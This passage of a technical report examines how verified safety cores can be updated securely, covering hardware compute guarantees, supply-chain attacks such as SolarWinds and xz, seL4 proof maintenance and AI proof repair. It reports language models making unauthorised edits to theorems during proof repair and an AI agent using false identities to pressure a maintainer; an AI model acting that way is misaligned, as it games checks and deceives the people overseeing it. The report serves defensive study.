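Three reports from 2025 apply group approval to a safety core that rival countries might have to share. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a small processor that would act as the chip's safety core. It could verify how someone uses the chip and optionally enforce rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers ways to build this safety core, including retrofits for existing chips.

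*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a scheme in which major states or groups of states would approve changes to the rules. Manufacturers would install the approvers' public keys when assembling the device, and every approver would have to sign a rule change. Each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months, and a chip without a newer version would lock down. A majority of approvers could extend the current version, to keep a disagreement from shutting down every chip.

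Requiring unanimity prevents one bloc from writing rules against another, but the approver most willing to take risks can then veto any new restriction. A k-of-n vote would remove that veto. Aarne and Petrie expect powerful states to resist such a vote, because other states could agree on rules that slow down the chips or models a particular state relies on.

Several problems remain open. After all the approvers sign a stricter version, one or a few of them could secretly extend the old version and keep using it in their own data centres. Their chips could not detect that a newer version exists. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but with three approvers, any two could then refuse to extend and make demands of the third. Chips could report which version they are running, but a state could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest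 keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, but leave the details to further research.

A witnessed public log might help. If chips rejected any extension that was not in the log, an approver couldn't keep an extension secret, but the rival blocs would have to agree on the witnesses.

The paper also favors rules that limit future rules, such as a ban on giving any state an advantage. It describes this as technically difficult, partly because nobody knows how to state such a ban precisely enough for a machine to enforce. A simpler rule would allow only changes that loosen the rules. States could then accept the system without fearing harsher rules later, but they couldn't tighten the rules if new evidence showed that AI was more dangerous than they had thought.

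Approvers must also trust the hardware that checks their signatures. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock down if the outputs differed. The circuit that compares the two outputs would still need protection, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build its own enclosure, one inside the other.

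## Attacks delivered through trusted updates

Signatures, thresholds and logs check whether authorized people approved a release. In two of the best-known update attacks, authorized people had approved the compromised releases. The SolarWinds attackers altered a program while the company was compiling it, and the xz attacker became one of the people entitled to approve releases.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) that attackers entered the company's network as early as January 2019. The government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that SolarWinds had first dated the break-in to September 2019. The company acknowledged in *An Investigative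 Update of the Cyberattack* that months of investigation had not established how the attackers got in.

In October 2019 the attackers tested whether they could insert code into Orion. From February 2020 they inserted a backdoor, using a program on the server that compiled Orion. *SUNSPOT*, a forensic report by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, describes how the program worked. It waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for a version containing the backdoor, and restored the original when the build had finished. It also checked that the swap would not break the build, because a failed build would have made the developers look for the cause.

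The attackers never changed the stored source code, so a reviewer who read every line of it would not have found the backdoor. SolarWinds signed the finished program as usual, and the valid signature covered the backdoor too.

Customers could download the affected updates from late March to early June 2020. After installation, the backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks, then contacted the attackers, who chose which customers to pursue. SolarWinds told regulators that about 33,000 customers used Orion and that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version, according to Krebs on Security (2020). The company later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of these customers through the backdoor. Some of the others never installed the update, or installed it on a server without internet access.

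SecurityWeek reported that the US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The two counts may differ because the attackers had other ways into their targets' networks.

This restraint made the backdoor hard to find, since most customers who had it saw nothing unusual. SC Media reported that two customers had contacted SolarWinds' support staff earlier about what, in hindsight, looked like the attack. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, told Congress that FireEye, the security firm he ran and one of the victims, received an alert in late November 2020 because a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. The employee hadn't registered it. FireEye assigned more than 100 people to investigate, and after following almost every other lead, they took the Orion software apart and found the backdoor. They told SolarWinds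 on December 12, more than eight months after the first affected update.

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own login credentials, and compares the results. An attacker would have to break into all three and make the same change in each. The comparison doesn't catch a fault in something all three share, such as the source code.

The same attack could compromise a verified safety core. Even if its proof covered every line of the source code, the cars might receive a program compiled from a slightly different file.

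### The xz backdoor

xz Utils is a set of free tools for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, looked after it as an unpaid hobby.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the xz project a small improvement, and more followed. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes these early contributions as apparently harmless even in retrospect. One of them fixed a problem with reproducible builds, a technique that might have exposed Tan's later attack.

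From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand the project over to someone else. Many of the email addresses in this campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes. Collin replied that his capacity was limited and that Tan might take a bigger role. By the end of the year Tan could add code to the project directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a release. The Intercept (2024) noted that Tan, as a co-maintainer, could add code without anyone else's approval.

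*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) treats that release as a critical change in the project's leadership and looks for warning signs in such changes. But an honest volunteer taking over from a tired maintainer would show much the same signs.

In February 2024 Tan added the backdoor, hidden in files that looked like test data. A compression library needs deliberately odd or damaged test files, and they have no readable source, so a reviewer has little to examine. The files did nothing without a script that was only in the release archive, the packaged download from which many Linux distributions compile xz. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirmed in *xz backdoor* that Tan had created and signed the archives and that the script had never been in the public source. Release archives often contain a few generated files that the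 source lacks, so an extra one did not look suspicious.

Signature checks did not prevent the attack. Persson pointed out on a Fedora mailing list that Fedora's xz package had included Tan's public key since May 2023. Anyone who checked the archive's signature would have correctly concluded that it came from a project maintainer.

On some Linux systems, xz is loaded into OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on those systems without logging in. Previously unknown people soon asked Debian to adopt the new version.

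Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new xz and 0.3 seconds without it. He traced the delay to the backdoor and published his findings on March 29, 2024, five weeks after the first affected release. By then the vulnerability (CVE-2024-3094) had reached mostly pre-release systems. This was partly luck, because a backdoor that ran half a second faster might have gone unnoticed until it reached ordinary servers.

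*Human-Certified Module Repositories* argues that review by several people, combined with public logs, would have made the attack much harder. This seems only partly right. A second reviewer who read the public source would have seen the strange test files but not the script that activated them. That reviewer might also have been a false identity. A contributor called Hans Jansen supplied a change that the backdoor relied on and was among the people who pressed Debian to upgrade, but he has no other presence online. A public log would have recorded the malicious archive as an ordinary release.

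*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes isolating the stages of a build so that the step that compiles the program can't read the test files. This would have kept the backdoor out of the finished library. An attacker who knew about the isolation would presumably have hidden the code somewhere else, but they would have had to put it somewhere reviewers look more carefully.

Afterwards Collin went through the project's changes one by one and posted his review notes on Tukaani, the project's website. He published clean releases two months after the disclosure. Debian stopped its builds on March 30 and reinstalled its build machines in case the malware had reached them. The precaution made sense because an infected build machine can infect everything it compiles, including the next compiler.

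### A compiler that infects its successors

A compiler translates human-readable source code into an executable that the computer runs. Compilers are programs too, and developers usually compile the source of a new version with the old version. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a backdoor can pass from each version to the next without appearing in any source code.

Thompson began with a harmless example. In the C programming language, \v stands for the character numbered 11. To add \v to a compiler, a programmer writes the number 11 in the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler translates \v to 11, so the programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler executable contains it and copies it into the next compiler it builds.

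A backdoor can survive in the same way:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds code that also accepts a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this version, installs it as the official compiler and deletes both changes from the source.

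The source is now clean, but anyone who compiles it uses the infected compiler, which puts both changes back. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that a flaw at a lower level, such as in the processor's built-in microcode, would be even harder to detect.

This form of the regress is particularly hard to escape. Trust in each compiler depends on the compiler that built it, and reading the source or proving it correct doesn't help, because the flaw exists only in the executables. An infected C compiler could put a backdoor into the verified boot program DICE⋆ without affecting any of its proofs.

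Such a backdoor is also fragile because it has to recognise future versions of the compiler, and a thorough rewrite could leave it unable to find where to insert itself. However, an attacker who can update the infected compiler could repair the backdoor.

### Checking one compiler with another

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops a test that uses a second compiler. Suppose engineers suspect compiler A, which supposedly compiled itself. They have A's executable, its supposed source code, and an unrelated compiler, T.

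1. They compile A's source with T. Call the result X.
2. They use X to compile A's source again. Call the result Y.
3. They compare Y with A's executable, bit for bit.

X won't match A's executable, because T and A translate programs into different instructions. But X and an honest A are translations of the same source, so they should behave identically. For compilers, that means producing the same file when they compile the same program. The table uses two-digit numbers in place of hashes.

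| File | A is honest | A contains Thompson's backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's executable | 38 | 52 |
| A's source compiled by A | 38 | 52 |
| X, A's source compiled by T | 71 | 71 |
| Y, A's source compiled by X | 38 | 38 |
| Does Y match A's executable? | Yes | No |

The second row explains why engineers can't find the backdoor by recompiling A with itself. The infected compiler reproduces itself perfectly, so the files match. (If an older compiler built A, the engineers use that compiler's source in step 1 and A's source in step 2.)

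Wheeler proved, with an automated theorem prover, that a match shows the executable corresponds to the source. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- T compiles the source correctly and doesn't contain a backdoor that affects this test. It can have other bugs.
- Compiling the same source twice gives the same file. A compiler that inserts the time or a random number will fail the test even if it is honest.
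- The computers, operating systems and comparison tools used in the test don't tamper with the result.

T can be old and slow because it is needed only for this test. It also doesn't need to be independent of A in every respect. Two unrelated compilers may share accidental mistakes, but they won't contain matching backdoors unless someone puts them there. An attacker who expects the test must corrupt both compilers, and engineers can make the attack harder by repeating the test with a third.

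Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including a small one with a deliberate backdoor and GCC, the large compiler used to build much of the world's free software. In the trial with a small C compiler, ordinary defects in how it handled certain numbers caused a mismatch. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack. A match doesn't rule out every backdoor, because one written openly in A's source would also appear in Y.

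### Reproducible and bootstrappable builds

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. Many builds aren't, because they record the time of compilation or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Once developers fix these problems, outsiders with the source can rebuild a release and compare its hash with that of the official file. A SolarWinds customer couldn't have done this without the source code, but an independent auditor who had it could have found that the official program didn't match the rebuilt one.

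The xz case shows why people have to agree on what counts as the source. Anyone who rebuilt xz from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, and the hashes would have matched. To detect the backdoor, they needed to start from the public repository, or at least compare the archive with it. Arch Linux switched to building from the repository the day before the public disclosure.

Reproducible builds don't remove Thompson's backdoor if everyone uses the same infected compiler. Diverse double-compiling can detect the backdoor, and bootstrappable builds try to avoid it by starting from a program so small that a person can check its instructions by hand. That program builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on up to a modern compiler.

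In 2023 the developers of Guix, a Linux distribution, announced that they could build more than 22,000 packages from a 357-byte starting program. The process still needed a running Linux kernel and a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes to direct the build, so the trusted base was much larger than 357 bytes. This is still an improvement, because those parts don't have to supply any of the code that ends up in the compiler. A safety core's developers could do the same for their compiler and proof checker, but they would still have to trust the processor.

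### The faulty CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, the firm that helped investigate SolarWinds, caused a larger disruption on July 19, 2024, without any attacker. Its Falcon software watches Windows computers for malicious activity from inside the operating system's kernel. CrowdStrike tested program updates in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but it sent update files describing new threats to everyone at once.

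One of these files contained rules with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. A new rule did check that field, which made the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker for such files had approved this one because it was written on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values.

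CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then. Many crashed again at every restart before they could download the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand.

If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those computers first and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000. After the failure, the company introduced staged releases for these files as well. A safety core's settings and data files need the same controls as its code, because a car with a verified braking program can still hit the wall if an update gives it the wrong stopping distance.

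### Update attacks in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent attacks required less patience than the one on xz. From June 2025, attackers who had broken into the hosting provider for Notepad++, a popular text editor, redirected some users' update requests to their own servers. The editor's updater didn't check the downloaded installer thoroughly enough to reject a fake one. The developers strengthened the check in December and gave a fuller account of the attack in February 2026. The attackers targeted specific users, so most users received genuine updates throughout.

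In September 2025, attackers used a fake security email to trick a developer into giving away his login for npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. They published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. Other developers noticed within hours. A week later, a worm called Shai-Hulud began stealing npm credentials from developers who had installed an infected package, and used them to infect the packages those developers maintained, more than 500 in all.

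In March 2026, attackers stole another maintainer's account and published two malicious versions of Axios, a widely used library for web requests. The versions stayed available for about three hours. Axios releases usually included a record of the automated build that produced them. The malicious versions lacked this record, but installation tools didn't require it.

In each of the npm cases, an attacker needed to control only one person's account to publish a release. The Update Framework's designers had warned against that arrangement fifteen years earlier. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent under test had used false identities to press a real maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused.

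### Controls that would have helped

Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, matched possible defences to the stages of the xz attack. The table makes a similar comparison for all the main cases, judging each control on its own. "Stopped" means the control would have kept the bad code off most devices, and "exposed" means it would have given someone a good chance of noticing the code. As is usual today, the proof in the last row covers source code and the developers check it.

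| Control | SolarWinds | xz | Thompson's compiler | CrowdStrike in 2024 | Notepad++ | Stolen npm accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | Missed: the company signed the altered program | Missed: Tan's key was trusted | Missed: the developer signs the infected program | Missed: the file was genuine | Stopped, if the updater had checked it properly | Missed: npm signs whatever an account publishes |
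| Threshold | Missed, unless the signers rebuilt the program separately | Stopped only if another signer had compared the archive with the source | Missed: every signer sees clean source | Missed: the file had passed its checks | Stopped, if the updater had enforced it | Stopped: one account would not have been enough |
| Two-person review | Missed: the stored source was clean | Possibly exposed: the test files were visible but the trigger was not | Missed: the source is clean | Possibly exposed: a reviewer could have counted the fields | Missed: the attackers didn't change the source | Missed: the attackers published without going through review |
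| Public log | Missed: the entry would have looked normal | Missed: the entry would have looked normal | Missed: the entry would look normal | Missed: the entry would have looked normal | Stopped, if the updater had rejected unlogged installers | Exposed, if the maintainer had watched for unexpected releases |
| Reproducible build | Exposed, if the second build machine was clean | Exposed from the repository, missed from the archive | Missed with the same compiler, exposed by diverse double-compiling | Missed: the copies would have matched | Exposed, if a victim had compared the installer | Exposed: the packages didn't match their public source |
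| Staged release | Missed: the backdoor waited, then affected few customers | Exposed: Freund found it in a test version of Debian | Missed: the backdoor can stay unused | Stopped: the first computers crashed at once | Missed: the attackers bypassed the release process | Stopped for anyone who waited a day before installing |
| Proof against a specification | Missed: the proof would have covered a different file | Missed: the trigger was outside the source | Missed: the flaw is in the executable | Stopped, if the specification had ruled out reading past the list | Missed: the attackers supplied their own installer | Missed: the attackers supplied their own code |

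## Keeping seL4's proofs valid as the kernel changes

The developers of seL4 have continually repaired and extended its proofs since 2009 as the kernel has changed, so their experience is some of the best evidence of how much work it takes to change a verified core.

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel reduced to basic services such as running threads, passing messages and controlling access to memory. Everything else, including device drivers and file systems, runs outside it as ordinary programs. A designer can use seL4 to keep a small trusted program, such as the car's braking monitor, apart from a large untrusted one on the same processor. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, describe a US defence research programme that tried this in test vehicles, including an unmanned helicopter. Attackers who had full control of a Linux system running on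 seL4 could not break out of it or disrupt the rest of the vehicle.

### What the developers proved

The developers wrote most of the proof in Isabelle, a program that helps people construct formal proofs and checks every step. The proof links four descriptions of the kernel. A simplified example of what they describe is how the kernel chooses which thread gets the processor next.

| Description | How the kernel chooses a thread |
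| --- | --- |
| Abstract specification | Run any thread that is ready |
| Executable specification | Run the first thread in the queue |
| C code | Follow the pointer stored at the head of the queue |
| Binary | The machine instructions that the compiler produced from the C code |

Each description refines the one above it, meaning the higher one allows everything the lower one can do. The abstract specification lets the scheduler choose any ready thread, so a kernel that always takes the first in the queue satisfies it. If all three refinements hold, the binary does only what the abstract specification allows.

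Linking the two specifications requires an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the kernel can reach. Taking the first thread is correct only if every thread in the queue is ready. The engineers have to prove that this condition holds when the kernel starts and that no operation makes it false. seL4 has many such invariants, including one that rules out references to objects that no longer exist, and proving them accounts for much of the work.

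The developers also proved security properties of the abstract specification. Integrity means a program can't change data without permission, confidentiality means it can't learn another program's data without permission, and availability means it can't take away another program's resources. Refinement carries these properties over to the code, although confidentiality needs some extra care. Klein and colleagues found proving the properties this way much easier than proving them about the code directly.

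The first proof, finished in 2009, covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports on its *Proof Statistics* page that designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. The group thought it could repeat the work in less than ten. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code, and verification found another 144.

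These figures from *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) show that the proof has grown much faster than the kernel.

| | First proof | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Processor architectures | 1 | 3 |
| What it covers | The C code matches the specification | Also security properties, and some binaries |

The company Proofcraft reported at the 2026 seL4 Summit that it had extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors. This required new proof techniques because some of one program's data can stay in the processor's registers after the kernel has switched to another program.

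### How a change reaches the verified kernel

In January 2015 Gerwin Klein, who led the verification, described the usual procedure on the seL4 mailing list:

1. The kernel and verification teams choose a feature, usually from an experimental version of the kernel that nobody has verified.
2. They isolate the feature on a separate branch that contains only this change.
3. The verification team updates the specifications and repairs the proofs for that branch.
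4. Once the proofs succeed, the team merges the code into the main kernel and the proofs into the proof repository.
5. A public file called the manifest records the exact kernel revision that the proofs cover.

By 2021, the developers had a server that automatically checked the proofs when someone changed the code or the proofs, and recorded which proof version matched which kernel version. Outside contributors could also run a quicker test, which checks whether a change alters the C code that remains after a preprocessor removes the parts the chosen configuration doesn't use. If the remaining code is identical, the change can't affect the proof.

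Approval of a new kernel depends on the proof checker, the specification and the people who can merge changes. As with secure boot, the old kernel has no role. The manifest also has to match what the manufacturer ships. Otherwise, a car could run a correctly signed kernel one revision newer than the one the proof covers.

Verification also removes a common reason for changing a program, the need to fix implementation bugs. In a second message, Gerwin Klein (2015) explained that his team changed the verified code to add features, simplify the interface or make the kernel faster, but not to fix such bugs.

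### Why a small change can break many proofs

Suppose the engineers want to save time by leaving blocked threads in the queue for a while instead of removing them immediately. This might take only a few lines of C, but it breaks the invariant that every thread in the queue is ready. Every proof that used this invariant then fails, including proofs about functions that nobody touched. The engineers need a weaker invariant, such as "every ready thread is in the queue". They have to prove that every operation preserves it, and change the code that chooses a thread so that it skips blocked ones.

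Each function has to preserve every invariant, so the number of combinations to check is the number of functions times the number of invariants. A kernel with 200 functions and 40 invariants would have 8,000. Adding a function would create 40 more, and adding an invariant would create 200. Automatic tools can prove many of these, but people have to prove the rest.

A feature can also affect several layers of the proof. In July 2025 the developers added a new kind of permission that lets a program on an Arm processor send an interrupt signal. The change history of the seL4 proof repository shows related updates to the proofs of access control, information flow, refinement and system configuration. Even the confidentiality proof for RISC-V, a different processor architecture, needed an update.

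Klein and Kolanski describe several ways to limit the damage:

- **Let the type system do some of the proving.** If engineers store an identifier as a 7-bit number, they never have to prove separately that it fits in 7 bits.
- **Refer to groups of facts instead of individual ones.** A proof step that uses "all the facts about object sizes" can survive a change to one size, while a step that names a particular fact may fail.
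- **Automate repetitive proofs.** One seL4 tool proves that a long list of functions preserves an invariant, and people deal only with the cases it can't solve.
- **Prove security properties about the abstract specification.** A faster algorithm in the C code then leaves those proofs alone, as long as the code still refines the specification.

These methods depend on engineers guessing correctly what will change. If a new feature cuts across the boundaries they chose, rebuilding them can take a lot of work.

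The developers also avoid changing the kernel by keeping policy decisions out of it. seL4 provides ways to divide memory and pass messages, but the system's designer decides which programs may use them. The designer can therefore reconfigure the system without reverifying the kernel. This is the Simplex approach of keeping a core fixed so that the rest can change. However, the security proofs apply only if the configuration meets certain conditions, which someone has to check for each system.

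### What changes cost

In 2015 Klein estimated that small updates took between a day and a few weeks, and that the team completed only a few larger features a year. He called predicting the effort "a bit of a black art". Most changes were easy to estimate, but a change to something central could invalidate a large part of the proof. That had not happened often, partly because the team chose changes that fitted the existing design.

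Klein and colleagues later found that the effort of writing the original proofs grew roughly in proportion to their length, but that a proof's length grew with the square of the size of the statement it proved. They measured a statement's size by counting the different definitions it relied on. If this relationship held for a whole specification, doubling its size would require about four times the proof effort, and adding 10% would require about 21% more.

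That would be a strong reason to keep a safety core small, but the evidence is limited. The relationship was clear only after the team excluded definitions that a statement mentioned but its proof never used. The relationship fitted only about 50 of roughly 200 Isabelle projects well in a wider collection, although software verification projects were among the best fits. The study also measured the effort of writing new proofs, and repairing old ones may follow a different pattern.

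The mixed-criticality (MCS) version of seL4 shows how long a central change can take. It gives each program a limited budget of processor time, so that a less important program can't delay a critical one. This affects scheduling, which is closely tied to the rest of the kernel. *Adapting to demand* (Brecknell, 2020) listed MCS among the project's open research problems. Klein and Kolanski cited it, along with support for several processor cores, as a change whose effects abstraction couldn't contain. In 2026, researchers at the University of New South Wales were still rebuilding the analysis of the MCS kernel's worst-case running time, another part of the evidence for it.

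Despite these costs, Klein and colleagues estimated that verifying seL4 cost less than conventional certification at the highest level of assurance. It cost about five times as much as ordinary good-quality engineering for embedded systems. That comparison covers the original development, so an owner who expects frequent changes should also budget for repairing the proofs.

### A separate proof for each configuration

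The original proof covered one 32-bit Arm processor with one set of options. seL4 now runs on Arm, x86 and RISC-V processors, in 32-bit and 64-bit versions, with or without support for virtual machines. If every combination existed, there would be 12, and each further yes-or-no option would double the number. A company that switches on an unverified option may be running a version of seL4 that no proof covers.

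The developers reduce the work by separating general proofs from those specific to one processor architecture. The general proofs rely on explicit conditions about the processor, for example that looking up an address gives the right result. They then prove these conditions for Arm, x86 and RISC-V. According to Brecknell, almost all the architecture-specific proofs concern virtual memory, which translates the addresses that programs use into physical locations.

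RISC-V helped with the other architectures because its address tables are so regular that one short function can describe how to search them. Brecknell hoped to reuse this approach for x86 and then Arm. Isabelle still had to check the shared proofs for each architecture, but people had to write them only once. The separation was still under way in July 2025, when the developers split another part of the refinement proofs.

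### What the proofs leave assumed

Each proof assumes that certain other parts of the system work.

| Part | What the seL4 proofs assume |
| --- | --- |
| Boot code | It leaves the kernel in the correct starting state |
| Assembly code | Each function does what its stated assumption says |
| Hardware | The processor behaves like the model in the proof, which simplifies devices and leaves out caches |
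| Compiler | It translates the C code correctly, unless a separate proof covers the binary |
| Proof tools | They accept only valid proofs |

The binary proof uses automatic tools to compare the compiled kernel with the C code. The comparison normally fails if the compiler made a mistake. It would also fail if the compiler had inserted a backdoor like Thompson's, provided the comparison tools were not compromised themselves. The seL4 Foundation is paying for work to strengthen and extend these tools.

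The boot code is also difficult because it decides which memory and devices the kernel receives, and these vary from machine to machine. At the 2026 summit, Daniel Schwyn proposed moving these decisions into a separate program that runs first and gives the kernel a list of resources. This would simplify the kernel's boot code and let engineers state more precisely what must be true when the verified part starts.

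Hardware assumptions have already failed. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read kernel memory. seL4's developers added a workaround for affected processors, although the kernel's code was not at fault.

A subtler problem is that information can leak through caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. Programs often share a cache, so when program A reads some data, it may push program B's data out. B's next read of that data is then slower, so B can infer which part of memory A used. The existing confidentiality proof doesn't rule this out, because its model leaves out time.

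Time protection is meant to close this gap. The kernel gives each program its own section of the shared cache. Some caches can't be divided, so the kernel clears them whenever it switches programs. If clearing takes between 20 and 50 microseconds depending on what A did, the kernel always waits the full 50, so B can't learn anything about A from the delay.

seL4's developers have built time protection into the kernel but haven't finished verifying it. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reported in July that the proof about the abstract specification and the work to extend it to the C code were both still in progress. The researchers' earlier approach had broken many of the existing correctness proofs, until they found another way to verify one key part. They are also developing a method for programs that need to communicate in one direction, because shared memory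 can reopen the timing channel.

Sison also argues that the existing proofs don't yet state what the kernel's calls guarantee in a form that a program's proof can use. A braking monitor, for example, might call the kernel to receive a sensor reading, and a proof about the monitor depends on exactly what that call guarantees. The proof of Microkit, a library for building systems on seL4, therefore assumes that the kernel's calls work as described. For a verified safety core running on verified seL4, someone would also need to prove that the kernel's calls provide the guarantees the core's proof relies on.

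### Language models that write and repair proofs

Changing a verified core would take much less work if software could repair the proofs. Most of the published results for seL4 come from a slightly different test, in which researchers remove the human proofs of existing theorems and see how many of the theorems a language model can prove.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a fairly small model proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems, compared with 27.06% in earlier work. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, reached 77.6% on a different set. Their model, also small, suggests next steps, and Isabelle tries each one. Other tools discard steps that lead to something false or repeat earlier work, and the search continues from the most promising position. If the search runs out of attempts,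 Sledgehammer, an automatic prover built into Isabelle, tries to finish the proof. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3% of the theorems.

The 77.6% success rate overstates how much work the system could save, because many of the theorems have short proofs. The theorems it proved accounted for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. When the human proof was longer than ten lines, the success rate fell to about 20%. In failed searches, about 61% of the errors came from steps that referred to facts, methods or constants that didn't exist in that context.

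Neither study tested repairs after a real change to the kernel, when the old proof is available but some of the facts it relies on have changed. *PROMISE* (2026), which also tests models on seL4's proofs, points out that real proofs must stay valid in a large body of code that keeps changing.

Better evidence about repairing proofs comes from xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents kept xv6's proofs up to date through 26 new versions of the source code. A typical update took 35 minutes and two instructions from a person. The longest took 12.2 hours, because a new check in the C code changed the specification and most of the kernel's addresses also moved.

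Those times are impressive, but nearly all of the changes were mechanical. The xv6 proofs refer to exact addresses in the binary, so even a trivial edit to the source requires many small corrections. The typical time is therefore a poor guide to how long a change as deep as MCS would take. Still, the results suggest that agents could take over much of the routine maintenance that Klein's team did by hand in 2015.

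### Why the prover doesn't have to be trusted

Finding a proof can be very hard, while checking one is routine. In the same way, it takes some effort to find the factors of 3,599, but anyone can multiply 59 by 61 to check the answer, whoever supplied it. Isabelle builds every theorem from a small set of basic rules and rejects any step that doesn't follow from them. A careless or hostile model can waste time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted as long as the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only truths. (Verifying the checker is a separate problem.)

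The model must also not change the theorem or its definitions. Suppose the theorem for the car's new core is "the car always stops before the wall", and a model can't prove it. If the model redefines "stops" as "travels at 20 metres a second or less", a car at top speed counts as stopped. The theorem's wording is unchanged and the checker accepts the proof, but the car still hits the wall.

Language models sometimes make unauthorised edits when repairing proofs. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) had models try to repair 12 failed Isabelle proofs from four projects, using several methods. Isabelle accepted 144 of the results, but in six of them the model had changed text it was supposed to leave alone. All six came from methods that let the model edit the whole file. When the model could edit only the proof itself, it made no unauthorised edits and produced 29 valid repairs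 in 36 attempts, only slightly fewer than the 31 from the equivalent method with access to the whole file.

A second program can enforce the restriction by comparing the files before and after the repair. It should reject changes to the code, the theorem or any definition the theorem depends on, as well as new axioms, which are statements the checker accepts without proof. *VerusWeave* (2026), a test of proof repair for Rust programs, has similar rules and also forbids models from marking existing functions as trusted.

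People then have far less to review. When Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify the cryptographic code of the messaging app Signal, the agents wrote more than six million lines of proof in four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Human experts reviewed every specification but relied on the checker for most of the proof. Maintainers could do the same for a safety core when an update only makes the code faster. If the update changes what the core is supposed to do, as in the slowest xv6 case, they also have to change the specification, and people have to validate it.

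## Changing the specification without losing earlier guarantees

Suppose the car's maintainers replace the specification "the car always stops before the wall" with "the car stops before the wall if the road is dry". They can prove the new core correct, because the new specification demands less, but the car is no longer guaranteed to stop on wet roads. The extreme case is a specification that allows everything, which every program satisfies.

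Murray and Sewell acknowledge in *Above and beyond* that seL4's original proof can't rule out faults in the kernel's specification. An upgrade that changes the specification therefore needs one proof that the new code satisfies the new specification and another that the new specification preserves the guarantees of the old one.

### What survives when one specification refines another

An execution is everything a system does in one run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats a specification as the set of executions it permits, so a new specification S2 refines an old one S1 if S2 ⊆ S1.

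Many guarantees concern one execution at a time. To check "the speed never exceeds 10", an engineer can look at each journey separately. Let P be the set of all executions that have such a property. If someone proved the property from the old specification, then S1 ⊆ P. If the new code satisfies the new specification, its set of executions C lies inside S2. Putting these together gives

C ⊆ S2 ⊆ S1 ⊆ P

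so every execution of the new code has the property. Nobody has to repeat the proof of P, or even know about it. A customer who privately proved something from the old specification can go on relying on it. The argument also extends to any number of upgrades, as long as each specification refines the one before.

Refinement is simpler for a single function. A precondition is what callers must ensure, and a postcondition is what the function then guarantees. Suppose a function estimates stopping distance to within 1 metre for speeds up to 20 metres a second. A new version can accept speeds up to 40 (a weaker precondition) or be accurate to half a metre (a stronger postcondition) without harming existing callers. If it accepted only speeds up to 15, existing calls with speeds above 15 would lose their guarantee.

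Many specifications only state what must be true when a function finishes. A function that never finishes satisfies any such specification, so a safety core's specification must also require the core to respond in time.

### A refinement can reveal a secret

Secrecy is the main exception. Consider a computer that holds a secret bit h, either 0 or 1, and runs this program:

```
b := 0 or 1 (either is allowed)
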